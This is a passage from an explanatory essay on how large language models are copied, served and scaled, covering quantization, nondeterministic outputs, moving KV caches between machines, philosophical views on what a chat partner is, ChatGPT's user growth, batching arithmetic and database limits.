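Operators also *quantize* the weights, rounding them to fewer bits so that they take up less memory and move faster. A 16-bit number can have 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, although groups of weights usually share a scaling factor that recovers some of the lost precision.

A quantized model is an approximation of the original, even if it has almost the same name. NVIDIA (2026), for example, publishes its own 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The model developers run can also differ from the one they trained. *fabric-lib* describes a transfer in which the training GPUs held 16-bit weights and the receiving GPUs got 8-bit ones.

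The 805 GB file DeepSeek released is already compact, at about four bits per parameter. A copy of it is identical to the release. If someone compresses the file further, the result may perform about as well, but tests of the original don't show that it does.

### Why identical copies give different answers

Two replicas with identical weights often answer the same question differently. One reason is *sampling*, a deliberate use of randomness. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the engine usually picks at random among the likely ones. Answers therefore vary even on a single replica.

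Operators can turn sampling off by setting the *temperature*, which controls the randomness, to zero. The engine then always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the output can still differ between runs. The researchers gave a model with 235 billion parameters the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other eight as "New York City."

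The cause is rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. In ordinary computer arithmetic,

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

because 0.1 vanishes when the computer adds it to something so much larger. As *LLM-42* (2026) explains, a GPU handles requests from many users together, in batches that change size from moment to moment, and it divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. The last digits of a calculation can therefore depend on how busy the service is. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can be enough to change which one comes out on top, and all the later text follows from that choice.

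Differences like "Queens" and "New York City" are harmless, but small differences can matter more when a model reasons at length before it answers. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that tiny rounding differences in the early tokens could lead reasoning models into different chains of thought and affect their accuracy. Changing the batch size, the number of GPUs or the GPU version was enough to cause this.

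Engineers can remove the variation, though doing so can slow the model down. Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant GPU code so that it added numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten code took 42 seconds to do what normally took 26. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports similar code with minimal loss of speed, so the slowdown may not last.

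Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, instead left the standard software unchanged. Repeated runs with the same type of GPU, software, number format, batch size and division of the model among GPUs almost always matched to the last bit. They matched even on separate GPUs rented from two cloud companies. The exceptions were some quantized models whose code added numbers in whatever order they arrived. The number of other people's requests affected the result, but their content did not.

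When Cankaya varied the conditions, the number format made the most difference, followed by the code for *attention* (the part of the model that relates tokens to each other) and then the type of GPU. *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that two programs can give different results even if each one gives the same result every time.

An exact copy has the same numbers as the original, so it has everything the model learned, including its mistakes. Under the same conditions and with the same random choices, it will also produce the same text. In everyday use its text may differ, and its behavior can differ much more if an operator gives it different instructions or tools.

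This variation isn't a serious problem for the second premise, because the argument needs only copies with the same skill. A doctor may also give a patient different answers to the same question on different days. The variation matters more to anyone who tests a model, because one good answer from one replica doesn't guarantee that every user will get it.

The weights also contain nothing from the conversations a replica is having. The intermediate results for each session are stored in a separate part of GPU memory, the *KV cache*, so a new replica can have all of the original's capabilities but no information about the person the original is talking to.

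## How a running conversation is moved between machines

To take over a conversation from another machine, a replica needs the conversation's data as well as the weights. Operators can move work in progress because it is data too, which is the argument's third premise. A well-designed system pauses the conversation for only a few hundredths of a second during the move.

### The text and the cache

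A session consists of the text so far, including any instructions from the operator that the user doesn't see, and the KV cache. The model uses all the earlier tokens to choose each new one, so every attention layer computes two lists of numbers for each token, a *key* and a *value*. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes the key as an index to the kind of information present and the value as the information itself. The engine stores both in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every token it writes.

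The engine produces an answer in two phases. In *prefill*, it computes the keys and values of all the input tokens in parallel. In *decode*, it generates the answer one token at a time and adds each token's keys and values to the cache.

The number of bytes the cache needs for each token is

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. *KV heads* are the parts of a layer that keep their own keys and values, and the head size is how many numbers each key or value contains. LLaMA-2-13B, which Meta released in 2023, has 40 layers with 40 heads each, a head size of 128, and two bytes per number:

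2 × 40 × 40 × 128 × 2 = 819,200 bytes

According to *Llumnix* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a conversation's cache takes up 3.2 GB at the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens, or about 0.8 MB per token. The model's weights take up 26 GB, about as much as the caches of eight such conversations. If the engine stores each token as a four-byte number, the text of one such conversation takes up about 16 KB, or 1/200,000 the size of the cache.

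Newer designs need much less memory per token. Qwen3.6-27B has twice as many parameters as LLaMA-2-13B, but only 16 of its 64 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. The others keep a summary of fixed size. According to The Kaitchup, a newsletter about running AI cheaply, each of the 16 layers has four KV heads with a head size of 256. The cache therefore takes 65,536 bytes per token, about a twelfth of what LLaMA-2-13B needs. But Qwen3.6-27B accepts conversations of up to 262,144 tokens, and the cache for a conversation of that length takes 17.2 GB.

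### Copying the cache while the model writes

Operators want to move sessions because they can't tell in advance how long an answer will be. If several answers on one replica turn out long, the replica runs out of memory and has to interrupt some of them. In a test at moderate load, Sun and colleagues found that 8% of requests were interrupted, and one of the worst-affected lost 50 seconds to two interruptions. Free memory can also be scattered across replicas. If three replicas have 2 GB free each, none of them can accept a request that needs 5 GB. Moving sessions solves both problems, and it lets an operator empty a machine before switching it off.

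The simplest way to move a session is to stop it, copy its cache and restart it elsewhere. Over a connection that carries 64 gigabits per second, 3.2 GB takes at least 0.4 seconds, and the user waits the whole time. Llumnix, a system built at the Chinese company Alibaba, avoids most of this wait. It relies on the cache being *append-only*, which means that the model adds new keys and values but never changes the old ones. The move has four steps:

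1. The old machine asks the new one to reserve memory.
2. It copies the existing cache while the model continues to write.
3. It copies whatever the model has added in the meantime, and repeats this until only the latest addition is left.
4. It pauses the session and copies the remainder, and the new machine carries on.

The amount left to copy shrinks quickly. A model that writes 20 tokens a second adds eight tokens during the first 0.4 seconds. In LLaMA-2-13B, the keys and values for those eight tokens take up 6.6 MB, which the same connection can carry in under a thousandth of a second. The two machines cancel the move if the new machine runs out of memory or the answer ends before the move is finished.

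In tests with models of 7 and 30 billion parameters, moving a conversation paused it for 20 to 30 milliseconds, regardless of its length. This is less time than the model needs to write one token. Other sessions on the two machines slowed down by at most 1%.

Sun and colleagues then ran 16 replicas of the smaller model on 16 GPUs and sent them streams of 10,000 requests. They compared Llumnix with a scheduler that gave each new request to the least busy replica but couldn't move it afterwards. For the slowest 1% of requests, the wait for the first token was up to 15 times shorter with Llumnix. The largest gains came with artificial streams that had many long inputs. When request lengths matched those of real ChatGPT conversations, the wait was up to 5.5 times shorter. When the number of replicas could vary, Llumnix matched the other scheduler's delays at 36% lower cost.

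A service with sixteen GPUs is tiny by today's standards. For a test with 64 replicas, the researchers replaced the GPUs with a timer. The test showed that the scheduler could keep up, but not how a large network would behave. The fixed-size summaries in newer models like Qwen3.6-27B change with every token, so an operator can't copy them in advance and has to send them during the pause.

### Sending only the text

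The model computed the cache from the text, so another replica can recompute it. *ServerlessLLM* (Fu, Xue and colleagues, 2024) uses this method for a service that runs many different models on shared GPUs. When a request arrives for a model whose file is on a server busy with another model's session, moving that session to another server can be faster than loading the file elsewhere. The busy server sends only the session's tokens, which take up kilobytes rather than the cache's gigabytes, and the new server rebuilds the cache from them.

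Recomputing the cache instead of copying it requires extra computing. Sun and colleagues found that recomputing 8,000 tokens took a 30-billion-parameter model 3.5 seconds on four GPUs, as long as writing 54 new tokens. That model has 60 layers with 52 heads each and a head size of 128, so its cache for the same text is about 13 GB. Copying that much takes at least 1.6 seconds at 64 gigabits per second, but more than 10 seconds at 10 gigabits per second. Copying is therefore faster unless the network is slow or the distance is long. Mell, a system from 2025, switches between the two methods.

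### What operators do in practice

Most chats can change machines without a live migration, because nothing is running while the user reads and types. The operator can send the next message, along with the conversation so far, to any free replica. Rethink Priorities points out that successive messages from one user may go to different hardware. According to Beckmann and Butlin, operators then normally rebuild the cache from the text, because storing and sending the old cache costs too much.

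That calculation is different for AI agents, which work through long tasks in many short steps. AMD's *4-bit KV Caching in LMCache* describes agents whose context runs to tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, about 95% of which stays the same from one step to the next. With a context of 100,000 tokens, an engine that has kept the cache processes only about 5,000 new tokens at each step, instead of all 100,000. LMCache, an open-source program, therefore moves caches that don't fit in GPU memory to the server's ordinary memory or to disk, and reloads them when the agent continues.

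Some operators routinely send caches between machines. *Mooncake*, the system behind the Chinese chatbot Kimi, does prefill and decode on separate groups of machines, as *scarcity is a systems architect* explains. One machine reads the question and another writes the answer, so the cache must move between them even for a single question. AMD and Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, have also built a system for coding agents around a scheduler and a shared pool of memory for caches. AMD has an interest in promoting such systems because it sells the chips for them, but reusing a cache does avoid reading the same 95,000 tokens again.

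An agent also has data outside the GPU, such as the files it is editing and the programs it has started. These are usually on a different computer from the model, so they can stay there when the session moves, as long as the new replica can reach them.

### Handing over a patient

People also hand over unfinished work, as hospital staff do at every change of shift. In *Pilot study to show the loss of important data in nursing handover* (2005), Pothier, Monteiro and colleagues had nurses pass on the details of 12 simulated patients through five consecutive handovers. When the nurses only talked, all the information was lost after three handovers. When they took notes, they retained 31% of it after all five, and with a typed sheet they retained nearly all of it.

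The typed sheet is the closest equivalent to a chat's transcript, and it worked well even when people used it. But a real patient's sheet contains only what somebody thought to write down. A nurse who has watched a patient all night may have noticed changes that are hard to describe, and the next nurse interprets the notes with different training and experience.

A replica that takes over a session avoids both problems because it gets the complete text and has the same weights as its predecessor. It therefore computes almost the same keys and values. Beckmann and Butlin expect the rounding differences to be too small to change what the model represents. Some apps, however, replace the early part of a long conversation with a summary, which leaves things out just as a nurse's notes do. An operator can also pass a conversation to a different model, which may represent the same text differently.

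### Three replies from three data centers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to deal with a difficult boss and gets three replies. A data center in Vancouver computes the first, one in Virginia the second, and one in Texas the third. Each reply takes the earlier ones into account, and the user feels they are talking to one adviser throughout. It is not obvious whether that adviser is the weights, which are the same in all three places, a replica, or the session.

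The philosopher David Chalmers argues that the *quasi-beliefs* a user encounters in a chat belong to something close to the session. Congdon (2025) explains in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* that, for Chalmers, a system has a quasi-belief if its behavior can be interpreted as showing that belief. A chatbot doesn't need a mind to meet this definition. Even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs about the shape of the apartment.

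He rejects the model because it is an abstract object, doesn't change during a conversation, and behaves very differently in different conversations. The first reason is the weakest. *Model weight preservation* notes that if a model were purely abstract, trying to preserve its weights would be like trying to preserve a favorite number. Companies store weights as files, which can be lost. The other two reasons are harder to answer, because the weights contain nothing about this user's boss.

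The replica doesn't fit either. Three of them took part in the conversation, and each was serving many strangers at the same time.

That leaves the *virtual instance*, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware. But a service can switch models partway through a chat, so Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user's partner is a virtual entity tied to a *thread* of conversation-based memory. A thread is a chain of instances, each of which takes over the conversation's history from the one before. On this view, the adviser in the example is a single thread that passes through Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, even if a different model ran in Texas.

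Beckmann and Butlin accept most of this but don't extend it beyond the virtual instance. They cite an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude had to write a line rhyming with one that ended in "grab it." Before Claude began the line, its internal activity already represented "rabbit," the word it went on to end with. The cache carries such plans forward from token to token. If another replica of Claude takes over halfway through the line, it rebuilds the plan along with the rest of the cache. A different model can't use Claude's cache, and after reading the same half-line it might plan to end on "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation that changes models probably has two minds in succession, if it has any.

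This is a good objection to treating the thread as a mind, but a weaker one to Chalmers's more modest claim about quasi-beliefs. If the new model gives the same kind of advice about the same boss, its behavior supports much the same interpretation. Congdon has the opposite worry, that threads are too easy to create. An engineer could alternate between two companies' models at every token, and Congdon expects the text would still make sense. He would say only that the weights and the preceding text produce each token, and would not posit a lasting entity as well.

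### Is the lasting partner an illusion?

Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, who came up with the example of Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, thinks the impression of a single adviser is false. He argues that the steps in a conversation are separate events, often in different places, connected only by a written record. A shared record doesn't make two thinkers one, just as a doctor who takes over a patient and reads the previous doctor's notes doesn't become that doctor. Birch worries that millions of people will attribute a humanlike mind to an AI friend or partner because of what he calls the *persisting interlocutor illusion*.

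Keeling and Street (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, reply that the second doctor in this comparison should be an exact duplicate of the first, with the same memories and habits of thought, because that is more like the relation between two replicas of one model. Such a duplicate would plausibly continue the first doctor's mental life, even if an ordinary colleague would not. They concede that this answer fails when a service sends some messages to a smaller or different model, so the illusion might exist in some chats but not in others.

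Keeling and Street's more ambitious reply is that the adviser is a character the user and the model create together, which exists in the conversation and was never inside any of the machines. They draw on Daniel Dennett's idea that a mind is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it predicts events better than any simpler description does. By that standard, the characters in a game of Dungeons & Dragons don't have minds of their own, because the players' minds explain everything that happens. Keeling and Street argue that a chat with an AI character has no such simpler explanation. They don't try to prove Dennett's theory, so a reader who rejects it has little reason to accept this reply.

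Birch also supports his case with *mixture-of-experts* models, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. He describes the experts as separately trained networks, each of which might run in several data centers. This is misleading, because each replica of DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the copying tests held all of the model's experts on a single four-GPU server. Beckmann and Butlin add that the choice of expert doesn't affect how attention carries information between tokens, because every token uses the same attention layers.

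Beckmann and Butlin's main answer to Birch is that the cache connects the steps of a conversation far more richly than a transcript could. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers and eight KV heads per layer, the prediction that follows 100 earlier tokens draws on 64,000 separate links to them. But if the Virginia data center receives only the text, as they say is usual, a transcript is all that passes between the data centers. They offer two ways to describe this, without choosing between them. Either each data center has its own short-lived instance, which begins by repeating its predecessor's history, or there is one instance with interruptions, and reconstructing the cache is reliable enough to preserve it.

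Birch has since responded that plausibly continuing a conversation in the same character is not enough for mental states to persist. Whit, who has an AI partner called Cal, quotes this response in *The Formula* and objects that some theories in neuroscience also treat the human self as a story the brain keeps reassembling. Even if those theories are right, a brain reassembles its story from much more than a written record. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) is closer to Birch's view. It attributes a persona's survival to the surrounding software, which keeps rebuilding the persona from logs, instructions and stored facts about the user.

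A running conversation is like an online shopping cart. A different server may handle each page a customer visits, yet nobody calls the cart an illusion. Chalmers uses this analogy, and *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* uses it against Birch. The analogy works for anything that its contents fully describe, which is how engineers think of a session. Birch can reply that a friend is more than a list of contents. But the third premise needs a session only in the engineers' sense, because the advice about the boss continues whether or not anyone was there to give it.

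The choice changes what the argument's conclusion means. If "the AI" is a session, then in an ordinary chat it influences one person. A chatbot with a billion users is then more like a profession whose members all had identical training than like one very busy adviser. A claim that one AI system influences more people than any human could must therefore be about the weights those sessions share, or about the company that chooses which weights they run on.

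## Serving a hundred million users, then a billion

Any free replica can take over a conversation. A single replica also works on many conversations at once, which is the argument's fourth premise. Otherwise, a service as large as ChatGPT would need a separate replica for every conversation, which no company could afford. ChatGPT is a natural test of this premise because it grew from no users to 1.2 billion a week in less than four years.

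### Counting the users

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's records to trace the chatbot's growth. The company released it on November 30, 2022, and more than a million people had registered by December 5.

Estimates for the next two months differ by a factor of three. The bank UBS estimated that 100 million people used ChatGPT in January 2023, about 13 million of them on an average day, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023). The New York Times, citing two people who knew the figures, gave more than 30 million users and about five million visits a day. The programmer Simon Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, trusted the newspaper's number more, because UBS had relied on Similarweb, a firm that estimates traffic from data that some browser extensions collect. UBS's 100 million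 covers everyone who visited in a month, and the newspaper gave no period for its 30 million, so the two might be compatible. The daily figures are harder to reconcile, because 13 million visitors would make at least 13 million visits.

OpenAI has since mostly reported *weekly active users*, the number of people who use a service in a given week. In practice, it counts accounts and browsers. Chatterji and colleagues explain that someone with two email addresses can count as two users, as can someone who opens ChatGPT on a phone and a laptop without logging in. Their own figures also leave out business and university plans.

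The 2026 figures also need care, because they don't all count the same thing. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and was about seven months late, according to TNW's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). On July 31, 2026, it announced a billion "active users," but CTV News notes that this covered all its products, including the programming tool Codex. A month later, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported more than a billion weekly users for ChatGPT alone, and on September 29 its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) put the number at 1.2 billion.

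Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, repeated the 1.2 billion figure in an interview with the newsletter Big Technology on November 2. He said ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in 60 days, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026). But if the total was already 1.2 billion in late September, most of that growth happened in the first of the two months. The totals are probably right as round numbers, but Fry's rate of 100 million new users a month is less certain.

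| Date | Weekly users | Source |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | over 100 million (logged in) | Chatterji and colleagues |
| November 2024 | almost 350 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| July 2025 | over 700 million | Chatterji and colleagues |
| October 2025 | 800 million | TNW |
| February 2026 | over 900 million | TNW |
| August 2026 | over 1 billion | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion | OpenAI |

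Between November 2023 and September 2026, the number of users doubled every nine or ten months on average. OpenAI replaced GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 and then with a series of later models, so no single set of weights served users for the whole period. Every user could have the new model without OpenAI retraining the old one.

The load on the service grew faster than the number of users. People sent 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day in June 2025, nearly six times as many. Chatterji and colleagues found that people who signed up in the same quarter sent more messages over time. They attributed this to better models and to users slowly discovering what the models could do.

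### Reading the weights once for everyone

In his textbook *Inference Engineering* (2026), Kiely guesses that when ChatGPT launched, only a few hundred people in the world specialized in running models efficiently. Such engineers mostly find ways for users to share a machine.

To write one token, a GPU has to move the model's weights from memory to the circuits that do the arithmetic. LLaMA-2-13B, for example, has 26 GB of weights. An 80 GB Nvidia H100 GPU can read about 3.35 TB per second from memory, so one pass through the weights takes at least 7.8 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token is about two operations per weight, which takes 0.026 milliseconds at the H100's top speed of 989 trillion operations per second. With only one user, the arithmetic circuits are therefore idle more than 99% of the time.

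*Batching* fills that time. The GPU reads each group of weights once and applies it to the latest token of every session in the batch. Suppose a model has P parameters of two bytes each, and the GPU reads M bytes and performs F operations per second. Reading the weights takes 2P/M seconds, and the arithmetic for B sessions takes 2PB/F. The two are equal when

B = F/M = 989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295

The *batch crossover*, a term from desigeek's blog post *Serving at scale* (2026), is about 295 sessions. Up to that point, the GPU can do the arithmetic for every session in the time it takes to read the weights once. Beyond it, each new session makes every pass longer.

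Sessions don't begin and end together, though. In the simplest kind of batching, the engine waits for the longest answer to finish before it starts a new batch. If four answers have 50, 100, 150 and 500 tokens, the batch takes 500 passes, which could produce 2,000 tokens. The answers need only 800, so 60% of the capacity is wasted. With *continuous batching*, the engine updates the batch after every pass, so another user's session replaces the 50-token answer as soon as it is complete.

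### Finding room for the conversations

Each session also needs memory for its KV cache. On an H100, LLaMA-2-13B leaves at most 54 GB for caches, and a conversation at the model's limit of about 4,000 tokens takes 3.2 GB. An engine that reserves that much for every session can fit only 16 sessions, far fewer than 295.

Most conversations never get that long, so most of the reserved space stays empty. *PagedAttention*, a method from the developers of the vLLM engine, divides the memory into small blocks of, say, 16 tokens each. A conversation gets another block only when its last one is full. The blocks can be anywhere in memory, and a table records where they are, much as an operating system tracks the memory it gives to programs. If the average conversation is 1,000 tokens long, about 65 conversations fit in memory that previously had room for 16.

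Sharing still slows each session down, because the GPU has to read every session's cache on each pass as well as the weights. For weights of size W and B caches of size C, a pass takes at least

(W + B × C)/M

One user of LLaMA-2-13B with a 1,000-token conversation could get up to 125 tokens a second. With 65 such users, each gets up to 42, still several times as fast as most people read. Together they get about 2,700 tokens a second, 22 times as many as one user alone. Real engines are slower because they never use the memory's full speed and need some of its space for other things, but the proportions are similar.

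Newer models have smaller caches. Qwen3.6-27B has about 54 GB of weights at two bytes each, which leaves 26 GB on the same GPU. Ignoring the fixed-size summaries that some of its layers keep, the number of conversations that fit depends on their length:

| Tokens per conversation | Cache per conversation | Conversations that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.07 GB | 396 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 GB | 39 |
| 100,000 | 6.6 GB | 3 |
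| 262,144 | 17.2 GB | 1 |

Unlike a grandmaster playing thirty opponents, a GPU can handle thirty short chats with Qwen3.6-27B almost as fast as one, because each pass takes only about 4% longer. But one user who gives the model a very long document can take up the whole GPU.

Operators can serve more users with long conversations by splitting one copy of a model across several GPUs instead of putting a full copy on each. Two H100s that each hold a full copy of Qwen3.6-27B have room for six 100,000-token conversations, three per GPU. If they split a single copy between them, they have 106 GB left for caches and can hold 16.

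### Reading, writing and repeated text

Prefill time depends mostly on arithmetic speed, because the model reads thousands of input tokens in one pass. Decode depends mostly on memory speed, as the cloud company Verda explains. They slow each other down when they share a GPU. A new 4,000-token question keeps LLaMA-2-13B's arithmetic circuits busy for at least a tenth of a second, and in that time each of the other 65 users could have received about four more tokens.

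One remedy is to cut a long input into chunks and process one chunk in each pass, alongside the next token of every answer in progress. Another is to run prefill and decode on separate machines, as Kimi's developer does with Mooncake. The operator can then add prefill machines when people send long documents and decode machines when they ask for long answers.

Operators also avoid processing the same text twice. A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two inputs that begin with the same 2,000 tokens have identical caches for those tokens. This happens constantly, because operators usually put the same instructions at the start of every chat and each new message is sent with all the earlier ones. *Prompt caching* stores the results for these shared beginnings and reuses them. It works only up to the first difference, so an operator who puts the user's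 name or the time at the top of the instructions loses nearly all the benefit.

### How long people are willing to wait

The largest possible batch is often not the best one, because it slows down each answer and users notice the delay. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes this tradeoff as a curve. At one end, a GPU produces the most tokens in total, and at the other, each user gets tokens as fast as possible. An operator picks a point on the curve for each product.

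In September 2026, OpenAI introduced an "Ultrafast" option for its GPT-6 Astra model, with up to 300 tokens a second at six times the standard price, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI年度发布会实录* (2026). Smaller batches are one way to reach such speeds, and they could explain the higher price because fewer customers would share each machine, though OpenAI may also run this option on different chips.

Better chips can improve both total output and response speed. *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (Friar, 2026) says that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, had a higher peak output per kilowatt and a shorter wait for each token than the commercial systems in the same benchmark. Friar works for OpenAI, but the test used a public benchmark and an open model.

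### A day at DeepSeek

DeepSeek published unusually detailed figures for its service over the 24 hours ending at noon on February 28, 2025. Its V3 and R1 models ran on servers with eight Nvidia H800 GPUs each. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces the figures, gives an average of 226.75 servers, or 1,814 GPUs, and a peak of 278 servers. The servers produced 168 billion tokens, generating each reply at 20 to 22 tokens a second.

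These numbers are enough to work out how many replies DeepSeek was writing at once:

168 billion tokens ÷ 86,400 s ≈ 1.94 million tokens/s

1.94 million ÷ 21 ≈ 93,000 replies

DeepSeek also runs prefill and decode on separate servers, as a diagram in Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) shows. Each server handled 73,700 input tokens or 14,800 output tokens a second, according to SourcePulse's *open-infra-index*. At those rates, the day's 608 billion input tokens would need 95.5 servers and its output tokens 131.4. The total, 226.9, is almost exactly the average DeepSeek reported. This shows how the servers divided the work, but it doesn't independently confirm the figures, since DeepSeek may have calculated the rates from the totals. Each decode server had about 700 replies in progress, or 88 per GPU.

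DeepSeek had already cached 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56%, on disk. Without prompt caching, its servers would have had to process 2.3 times as many input tokens.

DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour for each GPU, which put the day's cost at $87,072. Divided among the 93,000 replies in progress, that comes to 94 cents each, so the service could keep one more reply going around the clock for less than a dollar a day. At night, when fewer people used the service, DeepSeek moved some of the servers to research and training.

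The example also shows that "sessions per replica" has no standard value. Each layer of DeepSeek-V3 has 256 experts, and each token uses eight of them. If a batch had only 88 tokens, an average expert would receive fewer than three, and the GPU would have to read that expert's weights to process so few tokens. DeepSeek therefore spreads one set of experts over many servers and sends them tokens from all the sessions on those servers. If 100 GPUs pool their sessions, each expert gets about 275 tokens per pass, and the 100 GPUs form one replica with 8,800 sessions.

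### How many replicas 100 million people need

The following calculation is illustrative. It takes the number of messages from Chatterji and colleagues, who report 18 billion a week from 700 million users in July 2025, and assumes everything else. At that rate, each user sends 3.67 messages a day, and 100 million users send

100 million × 3.67 ≈ 367 million messages a day ≈ 4,250 a second

The number of replies in progress equals the number that start each second times the number of seconds each one takes. Queueing theorists call this *Little's law*. If a reply takes 10 seconds,

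4,250 × 10 = 42,500 replies

At 250 sessions per replica, the service needs 170 replicas at average load, or 1,360 GPUs if each replica runs on an eight-GPU server. DeepSeek had more than twice as many replies in progress as this service would, on 1,814 GPUs, so 250 isn't an unreasonably high guess, at least for models like those of early 2025.

Now suppose people wrote the replies and spent five minutes on each. The messages would take 30.6 million hours a day, so about 3.8 million people would have to work eight hours every day of the year. At the more usual 1,920 hours a year, it would take 5.8 million. One replica therefore does as many replies as about 22,500 people who never take a day off. That number has three factors:

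30 × 3 × 250 = 22,500

The replica finishes a reply 30 times as fast as a person, works 24 hours a day instead of eight, and handles 250 sessions at once. Only the last of these advantages comes from batching. Without batching, the service would need 42,500 replicas, one for each reply, but each would still do the work of 90 people.

The weakest assumption is that a person would need five minutes per message. A pharmacist could answer "does ice reduce pimples?" in a few seconds, while a lawyer might need a day to review a contract. But even at one minute per message, the work would take about 770,000 people every day. The calculation compares only the number of replies and doesn't assume that the model's are as good as a person's.

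Serving 1.2 billion users who write as often as the first 100 million takes about 2,000 replicas or 46 million people, 12 times as many of each. OpenAI could load the additional replicas within minutes if it had the GPUs.

### Peaks, long answers and agents

A service has to be ready for its busiest hour. Random variation hardly matters at this size. If people write independently of each other, the number of replies in progress typically varies by about its square root, which for 42,500 is 206, or 0.5%. In a clinic with an average of four patients, the same rule gives two patients, or 50%. Any large service has this advantage, including a large call center. Sudden surges after a news event or the launch of a popular feature matter much more, and so does the daily cycle, because people in the same part of the world sleep at the same time.

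Longer answers increase the number of replicas needed even more. A *reasoning* model generates a long text before it answers, and that text takes as much computing as any other text of the same length. If a tenth of the messages take five minutes to answer and the rest still take 10 seconds, the average rises to 39 seconds, and the service needs nearly four times as many replicas.

Agents can greatly increase the number of replicas needed. Suppose that 1% of the 100 million users also have an agent work for them for one hour a day. That adds up to one million hours a day, or about 41,700 agents working at an average moment, roughly the same as the number of chat replies in progress. An agent's context can be 100 times as long as a chat's, so fewer agents fit on a replica. If only 25 fit, the agents need about 1,670 replicas, ten times as many as the chats need.

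| Assumption for 100 million users | Sessions in progress | Replicas |
|---|---|---|
| Average load, 10 seconds per reply | 42,500 | 170 |
| Busiest hour, at twice the average | 85,000 | 340 |
| A tenth of replies take 5 minutes | 166,000 | 660 |
| Every reply takes 100 seconds | 425,000 | 1,700 |
| Average load, plus agents for 1% of users | 84,200 | 1,840 |

One percent is not a high estimate. ChatGPT Work and Codex, which run agents, had more than 35 million weekly users in September 2026, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). That is about 3% of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion, although many of them may use an agent for less than an hour a day. An operator can also move an agent's cache out of GPU memory while the agent waits for other programs to run.

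Sharing a replica therefore works best for short chats. A replica can still serve 25 agent sessions at once, but a user with several agents can need as much hardware as hundreds of people who ask a few questions a day.

### The database with one writer

A chat service also needs ordinary software, and some of it is harder to copy than the model. One example is the database, which Zhang (2026) describes in *Scaling PostgreSQL to power 800 million ChatGPT users*. OpenAI depends on PostgreSQL, a widely used database program, for both ChatGPT and the API it sells to developers. The load on its PostgreSQL database grew more than tenfold in a year.

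The database has one main server, which handles every change to the data, and nearly 50 read-only copies around the world. Together they answer millions of queries a second. Adding a copy lets the database handle more reads, because any copy can look up a record, but not more writes, because every change has to go through the main server and then reach all the copies.

A simplified model shows the difference. Suppose each of N servers can perform C operations a second, and w changes arrive every second. Every server has to make all w changes, so the number of lookups they can handle together is

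N × (C − w)

Suppose 50 servers can each handle 100,000 operations a second, and every server must apply every change to the data. At 10,000 changes a second, the servers can together handle 4.5 million lookups a second. At 100,000 changes a second, they can't handle any lookups, and adding a thousand servers wouldn't help, because each new server would also have to apply every change.

When OpenAI launched an image generator in ChatGPT, more than 100 million people signed up within a week, and the number of changes to the database suddenly rose more than tenfold. The surge caused the database's only highest-severity incident in 12 months. The GPUs may well have been busy too, but more copies of the model could not have fixed the database.

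Two details of PostgreSQL make changes especially demanding. When a program updates a single field, such as a user's email address, the database writes a new version of the entire row and keeps the old one for a while, so later lookups may have to skip over outdated versions. The main server also sends a log of its changes to every copy, and Zhang warns that OpenAI can't keep adding copies indefinitely without overloading that server. Engineers are testing a system in which some copies pass the log on to others, which could allow more than a hundred copies. The chain of servers that copies a model's weights works the same way, except that the weights need to be sent only once, while the log has to be sent continuously.

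A database slowdown can also make itself worse, because requests time out and the programs that sent them try again, which adds to the load. OpenAI limits how often programs can retry. It also keeps popular data in a separate, faster store. If an item is missing from that store, only one request may fetch it from the database, and the others wait for the result.

Model replicas avoid these problems because nothing a user writes changes the weights. Two replicas can serve different people without exchanging any information, whereas two copies of a database have to keep their account records in sync.

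The usual solution is *sharding*, or splitting the data among several main servers, for instance by giving each a different group of users. One person's records rarely depend on a stranger's, so in principle much of ChatGPT's data could be split this way. OpenAI has already moved some of the data that changes most often to sharded systems, and it no longer adds new tables to the old database. It has not split the rest because engineers would have to change hundreds of places in its software, which Zhang says could take months or years.

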